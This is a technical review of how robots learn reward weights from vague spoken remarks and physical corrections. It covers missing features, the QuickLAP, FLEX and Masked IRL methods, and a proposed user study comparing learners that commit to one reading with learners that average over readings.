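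*Asking Smarter Questions*, from October 2026, replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two paths. Merker and colleagues adjust the belief the robot formed from the demonstrations, keeping what it learned about well-taught features, discarding what it learned about neglected ones, and setting the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. The robot then picks the pair of paths with the highest information gain about the weights. Because nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, the paths differ mainly in those. In simulation, the learned reward after five questions was 13.0% better than with the standard method of choosing pairs.

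A user study with 12 people tested this starting belief with and without an explanation that named the doubtful feature. The belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward after ten questions, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload. However, people didn't significantly prefer them, and some disliked concentrating on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

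The simulations support that complaint. When one feature was in doubt, explained questions helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. The answers gave a lot of information about the named feature but none about how to weigh it against the others. A robot could therefore name the doubtful feature in its first few questions and then ask about whole paths.

Comparisons are also less physically demanding than demonstrations. On a standard workload questionnaire, people rated the physical demand of explained comparisons at 3.8, while a separate group in the earlier study rated explained demonstrations at 31.7. Overall workload was also lower for comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

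For "Keep away from that", the builder should keep the explanation but change the starting belief. If the robot discarded its belief about both weights, as the October method does for neglected features, it would lose what it learned from the remark about how the weights are related. The robot should choose its pairs of paths using the full mixture, and could introduce them with "I'm not sure whether you meant the laptop or the vase."

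An explanation can also name the wrong features. In the simulations, when the robot wrongly treated a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and performed worse until enough answers had replaced that information. Neither user study measured how such errors affect people, because the robot always named the right feature. In the desk example, if the user meant the cable, asking "the laptop or the vase?" would push them towards a wrong answer, so the robot should add "or something else?"

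## Handling remarks about a feature the model lacks

Suppose the user says "Keep away from that" about a cable, but the robot has features only for the laptop and the vase. The learner still assigns a 60% probability that the user meant the laptop and 40% that they meant the vase, because the probabilities of the objects it can represent must sum to one. The mean weights rise to 0.6 and 0.4, though the user expressed no view on either object. Marginalizing splits this error between the two weights but can't remove it.

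The mistake can also cause more remarks of the same kind. The arm may now pass over the cable to stay clear of the laptop and the vase, so the user complains again and both weights rise further.

### The number that rescaling hides

If the laptop and vase readings start out equally likely, a remark with probability 0.3 under the laptop reading and 0.2 under the vase reading leaves the learner with 60% and 40%. Another remark with probabilities 0.03 and 0.02 gives the same result, even though it fits everything on the list ten times worse. That difference shows up only in the total before rescaling, which the learner normally discards.

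One low total probability is weak evidence of a missing feature, because people phrase things oddly and any exact sentence is improbable. Several low totals in a row are stronger evidence, especially if the robot has responded between remarks. For example, if the arm already keeps well away from both objects and the user still says "Keep away from that", neither reading of "that" makes much sense.

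### A reading for "none of these"

To use this evidence, the learner needs an alternative to the listed readings. The builder can add a "none of these" reading, under which the remark leaves the weights of the laptop and the vase unchanged. Suppose this reading has a prior probability of 0.1, and the remark is four times as likely under it as under the listed features. The remark then raises the odds of "none of these" from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 0.31. A second such remark raises them to 16:9, or 0.64, and a third to 64:9, or 0.88.

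The table compares this learner with one that has only the fixed list. Both assume that the repeated remarks concern a single thing and that the laptop remains favored 60–40 over the vase.

| Remarks about the cable | Probability of "none of these" | Laptop and vase weights with this reading | Laptop and vase weights without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42, 0.28 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.29, 0.19 | 0.80, 0.53 |
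| 3 | 0.88 | 0.11, 0.07 | 0.90, 0.60 |

The probability grows only because the learner assumes that all three remarks concern the same missing feature. If it drew a fresh topic for every remark, "none of these" would get 0.31 each time and the evidence would never build up. The learner therefore has to carry the probability of a missing feature from one remark to the next, as it does with a user's habits. It should also count a repetition as new evidence only if the arm had time to respond, since "Keep away from that, keep away from that!" is one remark.

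"None of these" limits incorrect learning and gives the robot a reason to ask what the user meant, but it doesn't identify what to avoid. If the robot later gains a feature for the cable, it can revisit the stored remarks. Three remarks with a score of 2 would then raise the cable's weight from 0 to 1.5 and leave the other two weights at 0.

### How likely is a remark about something unknown?

The learner can use the laptop's position and weight to calculate how likely a remark is if the user means the laptop. It can't do this for an unknown object, so the builder has to choose the probability. In the example, the remark about the cable has a probability of 0.05 under the listed features and 0.2 under "none of these". The next table shows the results of other choices. The last column is for a user who means the laptop but words the remarks loosely, so that each has a probability of 0.3 under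 the listed features.

| Probability of the remark under "none of these" | "None of these" after three remarks about the cable | "None of these" after three loose remarks about the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 99% | 47% |

A value of 0.02 is too strict, and the learner becomes surer that its feature list is complete while the user keeps complaining about the cable. A value of 0.6 is too generous, and the learner treats ordinary vagueness as a sign of a missing feature, so it learns about half as much as it should from remarks about the laptop and keeps asking questions.

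Builders can estimate the number from remarks whose speakers have identified the object they meant. For each remark, they remove that object from the list, then compare how well the remark fits the remaining objects with how well remarks usually fit when the intended object is listed.

Adding "something else" to a language model's options is an unreliable way to detect remarks about a missing feature, because models choose such options too rarely. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions. They told nine models to abstain if no option was valid and announced a penalty for choosing a wrong one. The models chose a wrong option between 9.9% and 52.2% of the time, with GPT-5 at 11.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 20.7%. The size of the penalty made little difference, but saying explicitly that every option might be wrong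 helped much more. On questions that Gemini 3.0 Flash had always answered correctly in their original form, this instruction cut its rate of wrong choices from 31.2% to 9.1%.

The test did not include the strongest current models, which may do better. However, a model cannot check what a person meant by "that" the way it can check a mathematical answer.

Probabilities have the same problem as choices. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested models built to return a probability for each item on a list. When no item was correct, two of the models still answered every time, with an average confidence of 0.49 to 0.87 in their top choice. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that in video question answering, "None of the above" usually got a probability near zero even when the right answer was missing. It therefore seems safer to use the language model only to divide probability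 among the listed objects, and to calculate the probability of "none of these" separately.

### Pushes that no feature explains

Robotics researchers studied this problem with physical corrections before they studied it with language. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but the push also brings the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay near the table. Keeping a full distribution over the weights doesn't help, because the distribution covers only the known objectives, and none of them is right in this case.

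Their solution relies on effort. The robot works out how the push changed its known features, then finds the gentlest push that would have made the same change. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably after something else. The estimate of the rationality coefficient is

β = k / [2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push)]

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push and effort is the square of the force. Suppose k is 2, and a force of 1 straight away from the laptop would have been enough. A push with a force of 1.1 gives a β of about 4.8, so concern for the laptop explains it well. A mostly sideways push with a force of 3, away from the cable, gives only 0.125.

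To turn β into a probability that the known features explain the push, the researchers had 12 people correct a robot arm and calculated β with different features removed from the robot's model. β was significantly higher for pushes that the model's features could explain. The robot then multiplies its usual update by the probability that the push is explained, so a push it can't explain causes almost no update. This is a "none of these" reading in which the known features either explain the push or don't.

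In a second study with 12 people, the robot behaved significantly better with this method than with the standard one when the model lacked the relevant feature, and about equally well when the model had it. Participants noticed less unwanted learning but didn't feel that the robot understood the task better, which is expected because the robot had only learned to ignore what it didn't understand.

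For unexplained pushes, the method assumes that changes in the features follow a bell curve centred on no change. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, recommend setting the width of this curve with labelled pushes, because the robot never detects a missing feature if the curve is extremely wide or extremely narrow. An extremely wide curve gives every particular push a tiny probability, and an extremely narrow one gives a tiny probability to any push that changes a feature. In both cases the robot treats every push as explained.

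The 2020 paper also applies the idea to full demonstrations, in which twelve people moved a cup while keeping it away from their own body. The robot had no feature for distance from the body. From one starting position, no known feature explained the movements, and the robot's confidence was correctly low. From another, some of the movements also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that this was their goal. A cable lying next to the laptop would cause the same mistake with remarks, because every complaint about the cable would fit the laptop well. The error can become apparent in more varied situations, but not from a single remark.

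The method can also flag a missing feature when none is missing. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the model already had, most lowered it gradually. The mathematically best movement lowers it immediately, so their demonstrations looked like poor evidence for the right feature. The method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people move.

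### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot knows that its model lacks a feature, it has to find out which one. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for "feature traces" when β is below a threshold. To teach distance from a laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature's value should fall steadily as the arm moves away, so a trace of 21 positions gives 210 pairs in which the robot knows which position should have the higher value. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs. The robot adds the feature with a weight of zero, then learns from the correction that it couldn't explain before.

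A language model can shorten this process by guessing the feature and writing the code for it. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ALGAE, which shows a language model the robot's best path next to the person's demonstration and asks for the single feature most likely to explain the difference. ALGAE then relearns the weights, checks whether the new path is close enough to the demonstration, and adds another feature if it isn't. In the simulations, this check used the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have, so in practice the user would have to judge the new path. ALGAE also cannot remove a feature it added by mistake.

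### How FLEX edits the features

FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* from October 2026, can both add and remove features. It starts from a posterior over feature sets. With F for the set that the user has in mind and F₀ for the robot's current one,

p(F | F₀, u) ∝ p(u | F, F₀) × p(F | F₀)

The prior is uniform. Instead of calculating this posterior, FLEX has GPT-4o propose one new set in three steps:

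- **ADD** checks whether the current features cover the remark. If they don't, the model names one new feature and writes the code that measures it.
- **GENERALIZE** infers the purpose of the remark and may widen a feature, for instance from the laptop to all electronic devices.
- **MASK** asks about each feature in turn whether the robot still needs it, and removes those it doesn't.

The first experiment used a 9-by-9 grid with seven kinds of faulty feature set. Scores in the table run from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. The second row shows a method that lists every plausible feature and masks the irrelevant ones, and the third shows a method that makes one query for a whole new feature set.

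| Method | Only ADD needed | Only GENERALIZE needed | Only MASK needed | All three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Full list, then mask | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One query | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In simulated tasks with a robot arm, FLEX received five corrections in a row while the objects on the table changed. It learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features. A gap in the robot's knowledge can stay hidden when two objects, such as a laptop and a vase, stand side by side. In one stage, a phone lies next to the laptop, so the user has nothing to correct until someone takes the laptop away.

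Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly above ALGAE on task performance, on understanding what they wanted and on avoiding unintended changes. Against the method that masks a full list, only the difference in understanding was significant. The researchers had fixed the preferences in advance, and most were common, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They expect FLEX to do worse with personal or surprising preferences.

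Even with clear remarks, ADD failed in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%, with 105 separate trials per step. If the errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would involve at least one. The high scores suggest that many of these errors do little harm, but the test remarks mostly named their object, as in "Don't burn yourself on the stove". When a remark has several possible explanations, as "Keep away from that" does, the prompt for ADD tells the model to pick the one most likely object. The robot then commits to a single explanation again, this time through a feature it has just invented.

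### Keeping several feature sets

A learner could instead keep a few candidate feature sets and give each a probability. Suppose that after "Don't spill on my laptop", it gives 60% to a set with a feature for all electronics and 40% to a set with a feature for the laptop alone. The user later says, "It's fine next to the phone," which is six times as likely from someone who worries only about the laptop as from someone who worries about all electronics. The probability of the laptop set rises to 80%. FLEX would have replaced the laptop feature with the electronics feature at the first remark, and it has no step that narrows a feature again. It would need to add the laptop feature back and mask the electronics feature.

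Comparing sets by their probabilities would also do some of what MASK does, because a set with many features spreads its predictions over many possible topics. If users mention each feature in the set equally often, a remark about the laptop has a probability of 1 under a set with only the laptop and 1/4 under a set of four objects. After three such remarks, the smaller set is favoured 64 to 1. Like any inference from what a user leaves out, this is too confident if the arm never went near the other three objects. But the vase would only become less likely to matter and would stay in the model.

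Calls to the language model add the most computation. MASK makes one query per feature, so five sets of six features need 30 queries for each remark instead of six, and the robot must also learn separate weights for each set. If each remark has three possible edits, five remarks produce 243 sets, so the learner has to prune or merge them. Sets that share a feature can share its code.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to think a few candidates can be enough. Its model guesses which word a person is spelling with lettered blocks. The model proposes likely words from the blocks stacked so far, then uses Bayes' rule to drop those that would make the person's moves irrational. It was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of words, with a fraction of the computation. Misleading early blocks could still make it guess wrong,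 as they did the human players.

The evidence from conversation is more mixed. The method in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* keeps several sets of goals, adding new ones as the user talks and removing unlikely ones. At least one version matched or beat simpler assistants in every domain, at a slightly higher cost per round. A smaller test on 30 multiple-choice questions measured how well the method ranked candidates separately from how well it found them. It always ranked the right answer first when that answer was guaranteed to be among the candidates, but accuracy fell to 33% when a language model had to generate them, about the same as asking a model for the most likely answer.

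Ranking candidate feature sets well adds little when the right one may be missing. A learner that keeps several feature sets should therefore also include "none of these" as an option, and ask the language model for new candidates when that option becomes more probable.

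## Testing robustness to misgrounding with people

Researchers have tested several of these learners with people, with mostly encouraging results. The results could support the claim that a learner does better when it uses the user's words, when it trusts the language model's output only partly instead of taking it at face value, or when it averages over readings instead of committing to one. The third claim matters most for "Keep away from that". Testing any of these claims properly requires two learners that differ only in that respect. There are good tests of the first claim and a few that come close for the second, but there seems to be no published user study that varies only whether the learner commits to one reading or averages over them.

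### QuickLAP with simulated drivers

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested QuickLAP on a simulated driver who knows the right reward weights. When the car gets too close to a traffic cone, the driver steers away while saying one of six fixed phrases. The four roads range from two lanes with a single cone to four lanes with several cones, puddles and cars.

Their error measure rescales the learned and true weights to the same overall size, then averages the squared differences over the features. The error is zero whenever the proportions are right, so a learner that gives the laptop 4 and the vase 2 gets the same error as one that gives them 40 and 20. The measure can detect a misgrounded remark, but not a mistake about how strongly the person feels overall.

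The table shows the average error over the four roads. The middle column is for a learner that uses the language model's mask to choose which weights to change but takes the size of the change from the steering alone.

| Remark | Steering only | Steering and mask | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be careful" | 0.514 | 0.387 | 0.277 |
| "Watch out for that thing" | 0.510 | 0.369 | 0.206 |
| "Stay away from that thing" | 0.514 | 0.369 | 0.207 |
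| "Stay away from construction zones" | 0.514 | 0.369 | 0.209 |
| "Avoid the obstacle" | 0.514 | 0.369 | 0.188 |
| "Steer clear of the cone" | 0.514 | 0.369 | 0.167 |

Language clearly helps here. Even "Be careful" cuts the error by 46%, and naming the cone cuts it by 67%.

This is a weak test of misgrounding. In the middle column, the error is the same to four decimal places for five of the six phrases, so the language model almost certainly returned the same masks whether the driver said "that thing" or "the cone". It could do this because its input also includes how the steering changed each feature, and the simulated driver always steers away from the cone, which makes clear what the vague phrases refer to. QuickLAP therefore handles vague wording well in this test, but the test provides little evidence about what happens when the language model returns a wrong mask.

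The gain also varies by road. Compared with steering alone, QuickLAP reduced error by 70% on the road with one cone and 87% on the road with a cone and a puddle, but by only 23% and 35% on the two roads with other cars. The reduction of over 70% in the paper's abstract therefore holds only for the simpler roads. On the roads with cars, the largest true weight is on keeping away from cars, but the driver talks only about the cone, which may explain part of why the gain is smaller there.

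A version of QuickLAP called Language Only drops the steering from the update formula, although the language model still sees how the steering changed the features. In simulation, it did as well as the full system. Its error on the four-lane road was 0.202, against 0.206 for QuickLAP, and its error in a robot-arm task was 0.043, against 0.044.

### QuickLAP with experts and non-experts

Twelve expert users corrected a simulated robot arm with a 3D mouse while talking into a microphone. They had seen the path they were supposed to teach, and each made three rounds of corrections. Both versions of QuickLAP had lower error than learning from the physical corrections alone. The pilot's results have error bars but no significance tests.

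In the main study, 15 non-experts used a steering wheel and pedals to correct a simulated car. Each person tried all three learners in a random order, on a different road each time. They watched the desired driving, corrected the car, and then watched what it had learned.

| Measure | QuickLAP against steering only | QuickLAP against Language Only |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the learned behaviour | Lower, p = 0.040 | Lower, p = 0.015 |
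| Overall ranking | Higher, p = 0.022 | Higher, p = 0.048 |
| Understandable | Higher, p = 0.023 | – |
| Collaborative | Higher, p = 0.029 | – |
| Easy to use | No significant difference | – |
| Predictable | No significant difference | – |

Participants gave feedback in the same way for every learner, so the study tests whether the learner should use what they said, but not whether speaking is worth the user's effort. Abi Nader and colleagues suspect that people didn't find QuickLAP easier to use because the feedback process was the same.

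The p-values are all fairly close to 0.05. A study that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance, so a Holm correction requires stronger evidence. If the p-values in the table are unadjusted, none of them would survive a Holm correction across all eight comparisons. The pattern is consistent, though, and it matches the simulations on whether language helps.

Language Only did much worse with these drivers than in simulation. The simulated phrases were all about avoiding an object that the car has a feature for, but the non-experts often said things like "move to the right lane". The car has a feature for staying centred in its lane, but none for which lane it is in. The driver might have wanted to avoid a cone, a puddle or another car, and the phrase fits any of these.

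The update formula shows how this hurts Language Only. The earlier example had a physical change of 0.5 and a proposed shift of 2 for a feature that the mask includes. When the language model's confidence is 0.9, the weight rises by 1.97 with or without the physical correction. At a confidence of 0.3, it rises by 0.67 with the correction and 0.23 without it. Language Only therefore learns almost the same weights as QuickLAP when the words are clear, but it learns little when they are unclear because it can't fall back on the steering.

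Real users also made mistakes that the simulated driver never made. One person said "stay away" from an obstacle while moving towards it, and QuickLAP avoided the wrong update that the steering alone would have caused. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model interpreted this correctly because the road had a cone and no coin. These are single cases, and Abi Nader and colleagues say they have not measured how robust the system is to contradictory input.

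The results are consistent with the idea that soft confidence helps, but they don't isolate its effect. Isolating it would require a version of QuickLAP with the same masks and proposed shifts but a fixed confidence. The study also can't show whether averaging over masks helps, because no version keeps more than one mask.

### What misreading costs in flight booking

Lin and colleagues tested their flight-booking model on remarks recorded in 813 games played by pairs of online workers. In each game, one worker played a user with assigned preferences and told the other which flight to book. After each remark, the model estimated the user's weights and chose one flight from each of 1,000 random sets of three. Its score was the share of sets in which it chose the best flight for the user, so guessing would score 33%.

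The full model, which treats a remark as either an order for a flight or a description of the user's tastes, scored 59.1%. A version that used only the flight the words referred to scored 52.8%, and one that used only the description scored 57.8%. Both differences from the full model were statistically significant. For comparison, a model given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the other five would score 60.2%.

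The 1.3-point lead over the description-only version is small and was statistically significant only after five or more remarks. This makes sense because each new flight people ask for gives some evidence about all eight features.

This paper also contains the best available estimate of how much misgrounding reduces accuracy. The base listener, the component that works out which flight the words refer to, chose correctly 74% of the time. When Lin and colleagues skipped the update on every round where it chose wrongly, the full model's lead over the description-only version after six remarks grew by 4 points, to 6. With a 26% error rate, one or two of the six remarks would typically have been misread, so each misreading lowered accuracy by very roughly 2 to 3 points.

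Misreading remarks probably does more harm than this estimate shows. Skipping a misread remark removes the wrong evidence but doesn't add the evidence a correct reading would supply. The test set also consisted of the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the two players understood each other best. Other users' remarks would probably be harder to interpret.

The 4 points estimate how much a learner that has not committed to one flight still loses from misreading, not the gain from marginalizing. The model already hedges to some extent, because the listener gives every flight a probability, and weights that favour the second most likely flight keep some credit. Skipping the right rounds also requires knowing which flight the user meant, which no real learner does. A version that committed to one flight would presumably lose more, but the paper doesn't include one.

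Confusing the type of remark seems to lower the score by about as much. The idealised model that always picked the better reading scored 62.9%, 3.8 points above the full model.

An appendix to the paper tests two ways to estimate the weights directly from the words, without first calculating how likely each user would be to say them. They scored 53.6% and 52.7%. This is evidence for using a speaker model, but it doesn't answer the question, because all of these learners keep a full distribution over the weights and none commits to one reading. The appendix compares the two methods with the full model, which scored 59.1%, but they seem to be variants of the description-only version. Comparing them with that version is fairer and gives a gap of 4 to 5 points.

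Lin and colleagues expected a similar comparison to show little in the flight-only version, because with three flights on the screen it is usually clear which one the user means. Their task is therefore a mild test of misgrounding. But the data and code are public, so a researcher could replay the games with the most likely flight's probability set to 1 before each update. This would compare committing to the most likely flight with marginalizing, using real remarks and without recruiting anyone. The lower-scoring games would make a harder test.

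### Teachers who react to mistakes

A replay can't show how people respond when the learner gets something wrong. Sumers and colleagues measured this in their shape-collecting game by pairing each of 148 people with one of three artificial learners for ten levels. The score is the percentage of the highest possible reward, averaged over the levels. The same learners also replayed messages that teachers had written to human partners in an earlier round of the game.

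| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal (uses only what the message says) | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic (also learns from what the message leaves out) | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural network trained on earlier games | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner performed nearly as well as the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. Across replayed and live games combined, it beat the literal learner by 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The neural network did not differ significantly from the literal learner.

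All three learners scored higher with live teachers than in replayed games. The overall difference was not significant, but it grew over the levels (p = 0.02) as teachers responded to what the learner had just done. This helps users, but it makes committing harder to test. If people notice a misgrounded remark and correct it, a committing learner can end up with nearly the right weights, and the mistake shows only in the extra teaching needed. A live test therefore has to count corrections as well as measure the final error.

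Each of these learners handles every message the same way, so their scores aren't evidence for or against averaging. The type of message does matter, though. In a further replay, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 with only descriptions of features and 31.7 with only statements of the right action.

### The closest comparisons so far

In the most similar controlled experiment with people, Losey and colleagues had 12 participants use pushes instead of words to correct a robot arm carrying a cup. They compared their rule, which changes one feature's weight at a time, with a rule that changes the weight of every feature the push altered. In one task, the robot's only error was carrying the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

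When both weights were wrong, the single-feature rule learned a reward much closer to the correct one (p < 0.0001). When only the height weight was wrong, the two rules did about equally well overall, but the single-feature rule learned the height weight less accurately (p < 0.001). In both tasks, the single-feature rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt less need to undo what the robot had learned.

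However, the rule that changed every weight updated each feature as if the user had certainly meant it, whereas a marginalizing learner would scale each update by the probability that the user meant that feature.

The same paper has a small simulation in which one robot kept a full distribution over a single weight and another kept only its best estimate. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumed, the first robot's regret (the reward lost compared with the best behaviour) was 0.55 and the second's was 0.62. Both robots knew which feature was relevant, so the first did better only because it tracked uncertainty about how much that feature mattered.

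The nearest result for language concerns the speaker's horizon. Sumers and colleagues found that averaging over possible horizons worked better than assuming a fixed one. In their earlier simulations, averaging also made the learner's inferences more conservative, and we should probably expect the same from averaging over groundings.

Masked IRL offers the best evidence on soft confidence. Hwang and colleagues trained their learners with both perfect masks and masks from a language model, so the comparison is in effect a test of misgrounding. Deleting the masked features worked well with perfect masks but failed with the language model's, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the softer penalty worked with both.

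They repeated the comparison with a real arm, using 1,200 demonstrations from two experts. Compared with a learner without masks, the soft penalty cut regret by 59.4% with perfect masks and by 44.8% with the language model's masks. Mask errors therefore raised the remaining regret by about a third, even though the instructions were clear.

In a separate simulation with ambiguous instructions, rewriting the instructions and using the masks together raised the share of correct choices by 21.4% compared with a learner that did neither. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers ran the rewriting five times and trained on the most accurate run, which a robot in use couldn't identify.

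### A study that varies only averaging

A test of averaging needs two learners that get the same words and use the same candidate readings, reading probabilities, prior and planner. They differ only just before the update, when the committing learner sets the probability of its most likely reading to 100% and the marginalizing learner leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The study should cross this with whether the robot can ask questions, giving four conditions. Every participant would try all four, as in Merker and colleagues' study of explained questions. The committing learner should decide whether to ask before it discards the other readings, because once it has set a reading to 100%, it would assign no value to asking about it and would never ask.

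#### Producing mistakes on purpose

The researchers can assign the preferences and produce the language model's mistakes themselves. Waiting for the model to make mistakes would take too long and would give each participant a different number. Each participant gets a card saying, for instance, that the vase is a family heirloom and the laptop is about to be thrown away. The arm passes close to both, and the participant may refer to things only as "that".

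The software has access to what is on the card, so it can supply readings that are wrong at a set rate. At a rate of 20%, the leading reading is wrong for one remark in five and has a probability of 80%; at a rate of 40%, its probability is 60%. The probabilities are calibrated by design, so the study tests averaging instead of the language model. The rates are realistic because the flight listener was wrong 26% of the time and Masked IRL's rewriting missed the right command 24% of the time. A rate of zero would be pointless because the two learners would be identical.

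Each participant makes 40 remarks, five for each combination of two learners, questions on or off, and two rates. At about 40 seconds per remark, this takes just under half an hour. The learner should start afresh in each combination, with a new pair of objects. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* also used sequences of five corrections, which leave time for an early mistake to affect later behaviour. Its participants watched the arm in simulation because some of the methods moved it erratically. Simulation seems wise here too, since this study will make the robot err on purpose.

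Every participant should get exactly one or two misread remarks in each set of five. If the number were random, some people would by chance get more misread remarks with one learner than with the other, which would add noise to the comparison.

#### Choosing scenes that can show a difference

The two learners behave differently only if some path suits both readings. In the earlier example, the robot could pass the vase, pass the laptop, or take a detour around both, and asking a question carried a penalty of 0.15. The table shows the expected regret for one remark at the 40% rate, including the penalty for any question.

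| Condition | Detour penalty 0.1 | Detour penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit, no questions | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Marginalize, no questions | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Commit, questions allowed | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Marginalize, questions allowed | 0.10 | 0.15 |

If every detour were long, the study would find no difference between the learners, however well averaging worked. With short detours, the table predicts that averaging will help a lot when the robot can't ask questions and a little when it can, because the committing learner catches up by asking. The number of questions therefore matters as much as the regret. At the 20% rate, the gap on short detours without questions shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10.

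#### What to measure

**Regret** should be measured on new scenes that the participant doesn't control. Losey and colleagues found differences in what their robots learned but no overall difference in the regret of the paths the arms followed, perhaps because people were pushing the arms back into place. After each set of five remarks, the software can plan paths for a few hundred random desks and compare them with the best paths for the preferences on the card.

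**Wrong-feature weight change** is how far a remark moves the weight of an object the person didn't mean. Averaging the size of these changes is biased against marginalizing. Suppose the leading reading has a probability of 60% and a remark shifts the weights by a total of 1. The committing learner moves the wrong weight by 1 in 40% of cases, an average of 0.40. The marginalizing learner moves the wrong weight every time, by 0.4 when the leading reading is right and by 0.6 when it is wrong, an average of 0.48. Counting the updates that move a wrong weight would make marginalizing look even worse. If we square the changes first, so that one large error counts for more than several small ones, the averages are 0.40 for committing and 0.24 for marginalizing. The researchers should report the squared version and choose it before they see the data.

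**Questions** need both a count and a total time, since one long question can take more effort than two short ones.

**Burden** includes the extra remarks people make to repair mistakes, session length, and a standard workload questionnaire after each condition. Leaving out the repairs could make a committing learner whose users patiently correct it look as good as one that needed no correcting.

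The researchers shouldn't tell participants which learner they are using. Losey and colleagues told theirs so that people wouldn't have to work out the rule during the task, but this may have affected the ratings. The researchers should also test each learner on equally difficult desk scenes.

### How many participants it needs

Every participant tries both learners, so the analysis can compute each person's difference in regret and test whether the mean difference is zero. The effect size is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of these differences. For example, if averaging lowers regret by a mean of 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the effect size is 0.5.

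For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, the number of participants is about

n = 7.85/d² + 2

| Effect, in standard deviations | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.3 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 199 |

With 15 participants, as in the QuickLAP study, the smallest effect a study can detect reliably is about 0.78. With 12, as in many of the other studies, it is about 0.89. Effects this large may be realistic when comparing a learner that uses language with one that ignores it, but committing and marginalizing learners will often behave identically, so the difference between them is likely to be smaller.

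If the true effect were 0.5 standard deviations, a study with 15 people would find a significant difference only about 44% of the time. When it did, it would exaggerate the effect, because the observed difference has to be at least 0.55 standard deviations to count as significant. The 15 drivers in the QuickLAP study didn't rate it as significantly easier to use, but it may still have been easier. In the 12-person study of FLEX, the comparison closest to misgrounding was on avoiding unintended changes. Against the method that masks a full list of features, it gave p = 0.074, which is too uncertain to count either way.

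A sensible target is therefore 36 people, rounded up from 34 so that nine participants see each of the four condition orders. The main test should be the comparison without questions at the 40% rate, since the gap in expected regret is predicted to be largest there. At the 20% rate, the predicted gap is a third as large, so detecting it with the same amount of noise would take roughly nine times as many people.

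The interaction with questions is also harder to detect. If questions closed the gap between the two learners completely and the noise were the same in every condition, detecting the interaction would take about twice as many participants as detecting the gap without questions, because the calculation combines four noisy averages instead of two. With 36 people, the researchers could estimate the interaction but probably not establish whether it exists.

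The table assumes that we know how much people differ, but nobody knows this for this task. A pilot with about ten people would give a rough estimate, which the researchers could use to choose the number of participants before the main study. Collecting more remarks per person would also help by making each person's average less noisy, although people tire of correcting a robot.

Injected mistakes make the comparison fair but artificial, since few people would call a vase "that" five times in a row. The same participants could finish with a short round in which they speak freely and a real language model grounds what they say. If they also explain what they meant by each remark, the round would show how often the model misgrounds ordinary speech and provide data for the calibration check.
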